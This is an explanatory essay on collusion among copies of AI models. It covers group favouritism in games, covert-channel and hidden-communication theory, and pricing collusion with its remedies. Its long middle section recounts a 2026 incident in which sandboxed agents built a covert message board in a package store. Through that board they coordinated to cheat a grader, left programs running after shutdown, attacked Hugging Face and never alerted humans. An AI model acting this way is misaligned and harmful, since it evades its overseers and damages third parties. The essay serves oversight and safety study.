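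Group labels can also make models more likely to accept a wrong answer from their own group. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time when nobody had a group label, 16.7% when the others belonged to their own group, and 7.6% when the others belonged to a different group. Sharing a model family had no statistically significant effect by itself, and asking the models to reason before answering removed most of the group effects.

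A group label may matter less when favouritism is costly. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) placed OpenAI and Claude models in small societies with arbitrary groups. Once a decision had a cost, the label alone had little effect, and the agents favoured their group mainly because they had watched its members favour each other. When Chen showed OpenAI models a history in which everyone was treated equally, the favouritism almost disappeared.

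Telling a model that the other player is a copy of it doesn't always make it more cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) used a game in which players divide points between themselves and a shared pot. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. In one version, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 played each other, and each was told either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. Models told they were playing themselves contributed less when both players were instructed to put the common good first, but more when both were instructed to be selfish.

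Long and Teplica also ran games among four real copies. With the common-good instruction, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 more points per round, out of 10, when told it was playing with copies. Telling GPT-4o made no significant difference. These older models responded to being told they were playing against themselves, but the effect changed with the instructions and the number of players.

Newer models also differ widely. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* that telling models how similar they are to the other player can lead some of them to cooperate. When models instead judged the similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. A model that overestimates similarity in this way might cooperate with a different system as if it were a copy.

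In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), most of the 16 models cooperated with copies of themselves at least as much as with other models. This result doesn't require favouritism towards copies, because two players with the same cooperative habits will keep rewarding each other.

An operator should be able to weaken favouritism that depends on model names by removing or changing those names in prompts and messages. This would not affect the habits that copies share, and even without the names, a copy may reasonably guess that the agents launched alongside it run on the same model.

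### Longer tasks and higher stakes

The copies in these games had only points to lose. A copy that joined a real scheme might risk failing its task or being shut down, and the results on favouritism suggest that such downsides matter. Cassel and colleagues had Claude review hostile conversations between agents. In the conversations where the number of others left unreviewed affected its decision, Claude always stepped in when that number was below three, and did so less often as it grew. A model that cooperates for points may not cooperate when it has more to lose, or may think more carefully about how to succeed.

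The copies in most of these games also had nearly identical prompts. In ordinary use, one copy may have spent hours fixing a website while another read legal documents. If they then had to meet on one of several servers, each might find the server it had been using the obvious choice. Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, both because they will have been doing different work and because they won't all run on its models. Anthropic's clearest case, the shared branch name, came from agents that had all started at the same time.

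In these games, the copies also know that they have a choice to make, and they usually get a list of options. To collude outside the games, each copy would first have to notice an opportunity from its own context and recognise which option the others were likely to see. A more realistic test would give copies long, unrelated tasks that don't mention other copies, place the same unusual event in each, and count how many copies responded in the same way.

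## Does monitoring or closing channels prevent collusion?

Copies that can't exchange messages struggle to divide up work or respond to news that only one of them has. Operators who worry about collusion therefore have a reason to close the channels between copies, or at least monitor them. Security engineers have been trying to do this with ordinary programs since the early 1970s, but soon gave up on closing every channel.

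### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program on confidential data. Suppose a company uses a tax program that someone else wrote. The program has to read the company's accounts but must not pass them on to its author. Unlike a calculation error, which leaves evidence in the program's results, a leak usually leaves no evidence.

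Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds:

- *Storage channels*, such as a file that the program can write and its author can read.
- *Legitimate channels*, such as the bill for using the program, which the author has to see.
- *Covert channels*, which nobody intended to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

Total isolation would stop all of these, but Lampson considered it impractical. Even a program that only reads a file depends on the operating system, which other programs use too. An AI agent that browses the web and runs code needs far more contact with its surroundings.

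The alternative is to control what outsiders can observe, for instance by slowing the program down so that they learn nothing from its running time. This wastes computing time and works only for channels that somebody has identified. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever have a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system. Even a known channel can stay partly open, since restricting the form of the bill still leaves room for a few bits or a few tens of bits. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that closing storage and legitimate channels requires little overhead, but that closing covert ones seems to carry an "unreasonable performance penalty".

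### Why standards limit the rate

Lampson's cheaper suggestion was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. The relevant measure is a channel's *capacity*, the highest rate at which it can carry information with as few errors as the receiver likes. Suppose a channel carries one bit at a time, and noise flips each bit with probability p. Its capacity in bits per use is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

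If noise flips 11% of the bits, the channel's capacity is half a bit per use. If it flips 45%, the output looks almost random, but the capacity is still about 0.007 bits per use. A 20-bit message would then take about 2,800 uses, or less than five minutes at ten uses a second. The capacity falls to zero only when noise flips exactly half the bits.

Security standards therefore set limits on the rate of covert channels. The Orange Book, an American standard for secure computers from 1983, classed a covert channel as fast if it carried more than 100 bits a second, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Channels below one bit a second were acceptable in most settings. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) explains that the standard's higher security classes required developers to identify covert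 channels, work out the most each could carry, and deal with them under a stated policy.

The current American catalogue of security controls takes a similar approach. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists an optional addition under which organisations reduce the bandwidth of covert channels to a value they choose. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control isn't in the low, moderate or high baseline, so even a system that follows the high baseline doesn't have to include it.

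The table shows how long different messages would take at three leakage rates.

| What leaks | One bit an hour | One bit a second | 100 bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice among a million plans (20 bits) | 20 hours | 20 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| A random 16-character password (96 bits) | 4 days | 96 seconds | 1 second |
| A context of 128,000 tokens | 257 years | 26 days | 6 hours |
| A one-terabyte weights file | 900 million years | 250,000 years | 2,500 years |

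A limit of one bit a second would stop copies from smuggling out a model's weights, but it would hardly delay a signal to start a plan they already share. To keep a 20-bit signal from getting through within a day, an operator would have to hold total leakage below one bit every 72 minutes. Even that limit would let through a yes-or-no signal, which needs only one bit.

The limit on leaks has to apply to the whole group of copies, because their leaks add up. If 1,200 copies each leaked one bit a second to the same outsider, and each sent a different part of the file, the terabyte would take about 200 years to leak instead of 250,000.

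The National Computer Security Center's guide counts a channel as covert only if the system's rules forbid the two programs to communicate. It says that looking for covert channels achieves little if programs can already leak information through permitted ones. By the same reasoning, an operator whose copies share a folder or a message board should deal with those before measuring what one copy can learn from the load on a server.

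### How much can permitted traffic hide?

Copies usually need some open channels to do their jobs, so operators may have to look for unwanted messages in permitted traffic. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a limit on how much a sender can hide. In its model, Alice sends radio signals to Bob while a warden named Willie listens, and both Bob and Willie receive the signals mixed with noise. Willie only needs to tell whether Alice is sending a message, not read it.

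Willie can raise a false alarm, with probability α, or miss a real transmission, with probability β. Guessing gives α + β = 1. Alice wants to keep the sum above 1 − ε for some small ε, such as 0.05, so that Willie can do little better than guess.

The *square-root law* says that in n uses of the link, Alice can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n. If she tries to send more than that, then as n grows, either Willie detects her almost every time or Bob can't read the message reliably. The reasoning goes like this:

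1. Alice's signal adds power to what Willie receives.
2. Willie averages the power over all n uses. Random variation in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the longer he listens, the fainter the signal he can detect.
3. Alice therefore has to reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n.
4. At such low power, the number of bits she can send per use is proportional to the power. Her total is therefore proportional to n × 1/√n, which is √n.

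Alice needs a hundred times as much traffic to hide ten times as much data. Suppose a million channel uses can hide 1,000 bits. Hiding 10,000 bits then takes 100 million uses, and hiding a 20-bit signal takes only 400. A terabyte needs about 6 × 10²⁵ uses, which would take 2 billion years at a billion uses a second. The starting figure of 1,000 bits is invented, since the real one depends on the noise and on how much risk of detection Alice accepts.

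The law rests on several assumptions:

- The noise on both links is Gaussian, meaning that it follows a bell curve, and its average power is constant.
- Willie only listens and doesn't interfere with the link.
- Alice and Bob already share a secret that Willie doesn't know. In the schemes that Bash and colleagues describe, it has to be longer than the message.
- Alice knows a minimum level for the noise on Willie's link. Without one, the amount she can hide grows more slowly than √n.

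Some of these assumptions favour the sender more than real conditions do. Operators have the copies' weights and prompts, so the copies start with no secret the operators don't know. Operators can also delay or change messages as well as read them. Another assumption favours Willie, who knows exactly how strong the noise is when Alice is silent. Operators have no equally precise description of an agent's normal messages.

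Text is also quite different from radio noise. Bash and colleagues discuss a related law for messages hidden in digital files such as images, where a sender can safely change about √n of n symbols. These laws suggest that large transfers are much harder to hide than small ones, but an operator can't use them to work out how many bits could be hidden in a particular conversation.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites research in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, and an overseer could not detect them.

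### Do people collude when they can't talk?

Closing a channel prevents collusion only if the colluders need that channel to coordinate. Researchers can test whether they need it by running pricing games with and without communication and comparing the prices.

In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), students played rival sellers of an identical product that cost nothing to make. Each of 300 customers was willing to pay up to 100. In each round, the cheapest seller served all of them, and sellers who tied for the lowest price split the profit. Each group played 29 rounds without talking, then 24 rounds with a minute of group chat before each decision. The table shows the average price customers paid.

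| Sellers | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Without chat, groups of four or more hardly colluded, while pairs still kept the price at about half the maximum. This suggests that closing channels works well against collusion in larger groups of people but much less well against pairs.

Nobody had to keep a promise made in the chat. In theory, sellers hold to a high price because they would lose future profits by undercutting it. Suppose n sellers share the market equally, and the game continues after each round with probability δ. A seller who undercuts the others gets nearly all of one round's profit, then nothing once they retaliate. Keeping to the high price pays if

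1 / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ (n − 1)/n

The minimum is 1/2 for two sellers, 3/4 for four and 7/8 for eight. The formula doesn't include talking, which can still help sellers settle on a price and reassure them that the others will stick to it. From the 21st round of each phase, Fonseca and Normann's game continued with a probability of 5/6. That is below the 7/8 that eight sellers need to collude under the formula, yet groups of eight still averaged 55.2 when they could chat.

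If talking mainly gets collusion started, closing the channel afterwards may be too late to stop it. Fonseca and Normann had some groups of four chat in the first phase but not the second. These groups averaged 89.0 with chat and 67.0 after it ended, compared with 6.0 for groups that hadn't chatted yet. Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because groups that never chatted averaged only 5.7 in their second phase. But each condition had only six groups, the results varied widely, and the difference between 67.0 and 6.0 narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Prices also drifted down after the chat ended.

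Unlike competition authorities, AI operators can restart every copy with a fresh context, which erases an agreement unless the copies have saved it in a file or on a message board.

Messages can also be a poor guide to where collusion is happening. In *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) found that two firms can collude without talking more easily than larger groups can. They point out that firms already earning high profits this way have less reason to set up a cartel. An operator who searches only for suspicious messages may therefore miss the groups that collude most easily.

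### Do AI sellers need to talk?

Simple learning programs raised the same concern before language models did. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which independent programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a score for each action in each situation. They learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had programmed them to collude.

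*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Abada and Lambin suggesting that some of these patterns arise because the programs explore too few alternatives. In that case the programs aren't coordinating, but customers still pay too much.

The rival sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices through a public board even without a private channel. Anthropic describes this as collusion but doesn't report the prices. All the sellers had the same wholesale costs, so strong competition would also have pushed them towards a single price. The matching shows that agents can follow each other through a public board, but not how much customers lost.

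Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues provide clearer evidence from a market with two firms and two products. In each round, an agent at each firm chooses how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as its total output rises. The agents can't exchange messages, but they see the last 30 rounds of prices and output and can keep notes for themselves. They can collude by dividing the market so that each firm dominates a different product.

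The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded the competitive equilibrium. With no rules against collusion, half of 90 runs ended with the highest score, severe collusion. The agents had no private channel, but each could see what the other did from the public record of output and respond to it.

Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, with average scores of 3.2 and 3.0. Collusion therefore didn't require shared weights, at least between two firms that could watch each other. But Idowu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Keppo and colleagues in which larger groups and more varied algorithms reduced collusion among language-model agents.

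### Punishing the outcome

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also tested two remedies, again with 90 runs each: a written ban on collusion in each agent's prompt, and a monitoring program that could impose fines.

| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

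The ban made little difference overall. For pairs running OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the average score even rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

The monitoring program doesn't use a language model or read messages. It looks for patterns in the public record, such as each firm dominating one product. It first issues a warning, then fines the firm 35%, 75% or finally 100% of a round's profit, and can suspend firms that persist. A firm can reduce its penalties by returning to more competitive behaviour. In theory, fines deter collusion if

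pS ≥ Δπ

where p is the chance that collusion leads to punishment, S is the expected cost of that punishment, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion earns a firm an extra $100 and leads to punishment 20% of the time, the punishment has to cost at least $500.

The threat of punishment alone was seldom enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first penalty took effect around the fifth round.

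The result may overstate how much competition improved, because the program punished the same kinds of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion. Agents could have learned to avoid these signs without competing much harder. Total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that collusion became less profitable, but the fines account for some of the fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms leaves out much of what happens in real markets.

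### Remedies from competition law

Human institutions have many other ways to fight collusion. Idowu and colleagues group them into five kinds and consider how each might work for AI agents.

| Remedy | Human example | Version for AI agents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The European Commission fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower rewards, fewer tools or exclusion | It's hard to tell which agent is responsible, and an excluded agent can return as a new copy |
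| Leniency and whistleblowing | MAN revealed the truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity or a reward for the first agent to report | Agents may file false reports or collude in order to collect rewards |
| Monitoring and audits | Regulators screen bids and prices for suspicious patterns | Detailed logs, overseer agents and random audits | Similar behaviour may not be collusion, and agents may adapt to the checks |
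| Market design | Sealed bids make it harder for bidders to signal to each other | Less information about rivals, changing partners and mixed models | The same limits can hinder useful cooperation |
| Governance | Independent observers attend procurement meetings | Separate teams to run and check the agents, with a human able to stop them | People can't review millions of interactions |

Sanctions are poorly suited to copies of a model that disappear when their tasks end. A fine won't deter a copy that has no future earnings to protect, and the next copy starts with a clean record. Operators could instead apply penalties during training, which would change the weights that all later copies share. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chica and colleagues, who penalised simple learning programs for charging above the market average. As the penalty increased, collusion fell almost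 to zero. It's less clear that this would work for language models, which might learn to avoid detection instead.

Leniency works on human cartels because each member wants to save itself. Banerjee proposed in 2023 that a platform guarantee the income of the first seller to cut its price if the others then tried to punish it. If every seller expected a rival to take up the offer, they would all cut their prices and the platform would never have to pay. Copies that each maximise their own profit might respond the same way, but copies that share a goal have little reason to confess first. A copy might still report collusion because it objects to it, as some agents in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment did when others cheated.

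Monitoring is also harder when the agents are copies, because they often do the same thing without any contact. A program that searches for coordination would flag the 18 agents that gave their code branch the same name. Idowu and colleagues suggest auditing a group by rerunning the same situation with its communication altered or partly removed. If the copies still behave the same way, closing those channels won't solve the problem, and the operator has to change what the copies can observe, how they are rewarded or which models they run on.

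Changing what agents can observe has a precedent in human markets. The European Commission found that container-shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements, and it made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions. An operator could similarly hide rivals' individual prices from AI sellers, or show them only averages after a delay. This would probably have made collusion harder in both Anthropic's game and the two-product market, where agents relied on public information about their rivals. In a real market, though, customers need to see current prices, and a seller's agent could look them up just as easily.

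Restricting communication may also make it harder for agents to report collusion, Idowu and colleagues warn. Operators who cut the links between copies should therefore keep a separate channel open from each copy to the people responsible for it, and make sure someone reads the messages.

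## What happened when about 1,200 isolated agents found a shared channel?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel to measure how well its models could hack software. Each agent worked in its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer, and had no permitted way to communicate with the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate anyway, and roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

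Most of what outsiders know about the agents' coordination comes from researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed events from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. They believe they had records of just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

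The evidence has some weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the published account. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days at the company, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the group was. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained false entries that agents had created, apparently as small tests.

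### A message board made of folder names

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Its developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks can't be solved that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

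Many of the agents that were stuck tried to get the answer another way, through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use in place of the internet. All the agents used the same store, and it didn't hide one user's activity from another. About seven hours after discovering that it could create folders there, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. On the evening of 8 July, it created a folder whose name began with "zzHELP" and ended with "SEEK_IDEA". Any agent that listed the folders could read the request and answer by creating another folder.

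An agent could create a folder using only the permissions it needed to install packages. In Lampson's terms, this was a storage channel, which security engineers have long considered fairly easy to close.

OpenAI had already closed one such channel without realising how much agents relied on it. Agents in training had been leaving notes in Artifactory since 12 May, when one of them asked the others for a missing file. In early July, heavy agent traffic made Artifactory unavailable, and OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The ExploitGym runs studied by Wijk and colleagues began on the evening of 7 July. Within 20 hours, some agents were communicating through the rebuilt Artifactory by a different method. This first board started about five hours before the main one and never attracted as many agents.

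### From one request to 70,000 messages

The main board grew quickly:

| Time since the first message | Agents | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 53 | 1,188 |
| 6 hours | 76 | 1,953 |
| About 5 days | About 1,200 | Over 70,000, including files |

The final total averages about 58 messages and files per agent, or one every two hours. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project, which had a permitted channel, sent about 270 each in 88 hours. The average understates the real rate on the board, because many agents joined late, after OpenAI launched more runs on 10 and 11 July.

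About half of the messages and files that the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, and a quarter were questions or requests. Only 5% were explicitly about coordination, such as assignments and instructions to wait.

Sharing information helped the agents almost immediately. Within an hour of the first message, one agent proposed a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. Agents with impossible tasks had no real flag to compare with the result, so they couldn't check the method this way. But in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that another agent with a solvable task solved it properly and confirmed that the two flags matched. All this took less than four hours.

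The agents kept working after they found the flag because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic grader would also check how they had found it. Hundreds of them therefore began joint projects to fool the grader. One of these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly a search for information about how the grader worked.

### Short messages and a crowded list

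Folder names have a character limit, and Cotra says this is why the messages were so terse. Agents began them with "zz" because their usual tool listed names in reverse alphabetical order, so the messages appeared above the store's ordinary entries.

Files were much too long to fit in a folder name, so agents wrote scripts that cut a file into pieces, encoded each piece as text and posted the pieces as separate entries. Other agents' scripts put the pieces back together. Between 7 and 13 July, the investigators identified 5,161 files spread over about 973,000 entries, an average of 189 per file.

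One of the published pieces contains 180 characters of encoded data, or 135 bytes. If that is typical, the whole group posted about 130 megabytes of file data in five days, or 2,400 bits a second. That was plenty for sharing notes and small programs, but a one-terabyte file of model weights would have taken about a century. The store could perhaps have carried much more than the agents sent. The transfers were also not very reliable. The investigators could decode 4,489 of the 5,855 files in the full copy of the board, and the rest appeared to be incomplete or corrupted.

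All these entries went into one list, which soon became too long to read. By the evening of 9 July it had reached 14 megabytes. At four characters per token, that is 3.5 million tokens, or 27 times the size of a 128,000-token context.

One agent responded by creating a mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages. It announced the mailbox on the board, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first. It then tried to reply to another agent by mailbox, but found that the other agent didn't have one. Its own mailbox stayed empty for about five hours.

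A mailbox is a convention in the sense discussed earlier, because it is useful only if other agents expect to find messages there. Mailboxes spread once agents could see working examples. Seven minutes after one agent created a mailbox, another looked at it, copied the idea, and eventually collected 124 entries in its own. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 entries on the board used mailboxes.

### Dividing the work

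About ten hours after the board started, an agent arrived with exactly the same task as the board's founder but a far larger budget, which let it run much longer. It chose a name that included the budget's size. The investigators give the name as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the number. The two agents could easily have repeated each other's work, but the founder's budget was running out, so it sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over.

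PHASEONE[big] wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began to hand out work. It sent hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more prominent. No single leader ever issued most of the group's assignments. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

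Agents' roles also depended partly on their remaining budgets. The group wanted to know how the grader ran, but an agent shut down as soon as it submitted its answer, so it couldn't watch the grading and report back. Some agents therefore left behind a small program that would post to the board after the agent shut down. This could spoil the agent's own submission, so coordinators told longer-running agents to recruit others near the end of their budgets for this.

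The first few attempts on 9 July showed that the idea could work, but interest faded until PHASEONE[big] gave the project new owners. Attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, an agent with technical help from about half a dozen others sent back the beginning of the command that started the grader. No agent could have done this alone, because the agent that took the risk was no longer running when the result arrived.

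Agents didn't always keep their promises. The agent that first proposed these programs had agreed to try a more ambitious version, but it deleted its program minutes before submitting. It had calculated that the group would learn too little to justify the risk to its own task. Another agent agreed to a risky test and then asked for a two-hour delay. After a third agent pressed it to honour its commitment, it seems to have gone ahead, although the investigators aren't certain.

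Pooling information sometimes made the group overconfident. The agents' sandboxes occasionally restarted without explanation, and agents collected reports on the board to work out why. They repeatedly inferred patterns from a few cases and forecast the next wave of restarts. One agent predicted a wave and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the wave didn't arrive when predicted.

### Holds and vetoes

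Agents that shared files and tools often got in each other's way. Cotra says coordinators began telling agents to "hold" or "go" when they realised too many were about to take the same route at once. Some shared resources had an owner, which decided who could use them. An agent with a risky plan would often post it first so that others could approve or veto it. Cotra found that agents mostly obeyed.

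In one case that worked well, only agent B was allowed to write to a particular shared file. The file disappeared, and B didn't respond. Agent D had a backup but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up what the team had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, waited for a veto, and restored the file when none came. B later returned, thanked D, and agreed to leave the file alone.

In another case, an agent announced a higher-stakes plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied, so it went ahead. With the nine-second turns used in earlier examples, 40 seconds would allow four turns. But an agent in the middle of its own work might not check the board in that time, so the lack of replies was weak evidence that nobody disagreed.

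An agent's silence can be informative when others expect a message from it. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash its own sandbox and promised to report the result, but never did. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the sandbox had crashed permanently and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Agents could ask each other to wait, but they couldn't enforce it. One agent found that another had overwritten a shared set of files after being told to wait, so the first agent's next job would have run the wrong program. OpenAI quotes another agent complaining that a peer's programs were blocking its queue every one to three minutes and that the peer had ignored requests to pause.

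Agents could also be too willing to follow instructions. One stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because it recognised that this went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. But a veto could restrain the group. One agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be social engineering.

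### Who wrote the message?

Any agent could post under any name. Around 07:00 on 13 July, more than four days after the board started, one agent admitted it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action nobody wanted. The agents then began signing important messages.

Each agent posted a public key next to its name, which let others check its later signatures. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not that the claim was honest.

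The first agent posted its key at 07:33, and 18 more had posted theirs by 09:51. Signing spread much faster than mailboxes had, perhaps because a signed message could be useful as soon as one other agent checked it. By the end of the day, the 19 agents had signed 429 messages, a tiny fraction of the board's traffic. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying the signature.

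### Who joined in, and who objected?

Early on 11 July, when about 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack, an agent posted a working method for obtaining data from Hugging Face. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack, although some may have taken part only briefly.

Most of the agents didn't need an order to join. The investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, though they didn't check the classifications closely. Agents could have several reasons: 97 wanted information about the grader, 25 had received an assignment or were following a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents or the group. One piece of news seems to have been enough to redirect hundreds of agents that were already looking for the same thing.

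The 90% figure doesn't measure what share of randomly chosen copies of the model would have joined. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 ended up on the board. Many of those had been looking for a way to cheat before they found the board. Some agents saw the board and left. OpenAI quotes two that called the activity unethical or hacking and declined to take part.

No agent is known to have alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. That is less than the 1 percent of agents that the earlier secrecy calculation assumed would report a scheme. In Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, by contrast, many agents openly protested.

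However, the agents in this incident had no obvious way to report anything. One of the few that considered reporting noted that there was no user to notify, and another decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. None of them searched for a way to reach someone. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority. It is unknown how many would have used a reporting channel if OpenAI had provided one.

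OpenAI's staff could have read the board, since the agents made little effort to hide it from people. On 27 June, security staff investigating an alert traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that the run could continue, and the leaders who handled the outage a week later didn't know about the board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs.

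OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running on these evaluations. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anyone who listed the folders could have seen the agents' messages, so they weren't the hard-to-detect kind that the theory of hidden communication deals with.

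### When the coordinators stopped

Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment. The eleven agents that the investigators' AI analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down, because no agent had mentioned that so many budgets were about to run out, but they don't know what the process was.

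Activity in the attack had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The group had lost its coordinators, many ordinary participants had stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little that helped with the grader. The timing doesn't show which of these contributed most to the decline.

The remaining agents reorganised. About 30 hours after the mass stop, an agent that had become an important coordinator posted the first signed message, and the group turned its attention from Hugging Face back to Artifactory.

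The board outlasted the agents that built it, and after 13 July a later set of agents rediscovered it and adopted the signing method. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain access. On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for communication.

### How much did the channel contribute?

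Before they could communicate, the agents behaved alike enough to end up in the same place. Working separately, many got stuck, turned to the same package store and looked for ways to cheat. Different agents independently set up message boards there, and later at least two came up with the mailbox.

The joint projects began only after the agents had a channel. Without one, no agent could have taken over another's notes, learned from another's failed test or heard that the method for finding flags worked. Wijk and colleagues believe that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's milestones alone. Nobody has tested this judgement by repeating the evaluation with the board blocked.

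A basic channel was enough for the agents. Its entries were short, and it had no mailboxes, no way to confirm who had written a message and no guarantee that anyone would read one. Agents added the features they needed on top. The investigators don't list signal delay among the problems they describe.

Shared training may explain why so many agents started using the board so quickly. About 95% of them ran on a single research model. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed to leave out too much for an outsider to follow. They suggest that the agents already had much of the missing context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

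The agents may also have learned to look for channels during training. OpenAI trains some models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a channel, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply over one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. So the incident doesn't show that agents without such training would organise themselves as readily. Newcomers could also learn the format from the many messages already on the board, and the available evidence doesn't show how much they learned this way rather than in training.

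Import AI (2026) takes the incident as evidence that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than humans. The speed is hard to dispute, since few groups of strangers could create a working organisation of this size in five days. The evidence for better coordination is weaker, because the agents ignored holds, set impossible deadlines and acted on false forecasts, and no human group attempted the same thing for comparison. Cotra, who calls the incident possibly the clearest warning shot we will ever get, also describes many of these failures.

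The group's largest mistake, which nearly all its members seem to have shared, was misunderstanding the grader they spent days trying to fool. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so the agents had everything they needed for a perfect score within four hours of the first message. An agent on the board had warned that the flag alone might not be enough, citing the published paper, and that belief spread through the board as effectively as real discoveries did. According to OpenAI, all the work that followed did nothing to improve the agents' scores.

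## Do copies of one model pursue the same ends when their tasks differ?

Each agent in the July 2026 incident had its own task, yet hundreds of them worked on the same projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to help. Much of the theory of coordination assumes a common purpose like this. When ten copies with the same goal need to agree on a backup address, one message can be enough, because none of them gains by lying. If their goals conflict, even a message that arrives on time may be a bluff. The copies then need more messages to bargain over who gives way, check each other's claims and enforce the deal.

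Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that failed bargaining between advanced AI systems could be catastrophic, and argues that successfully aligning those systems is not enough to prevent such failures.

### Goals about the copy and goals about the world

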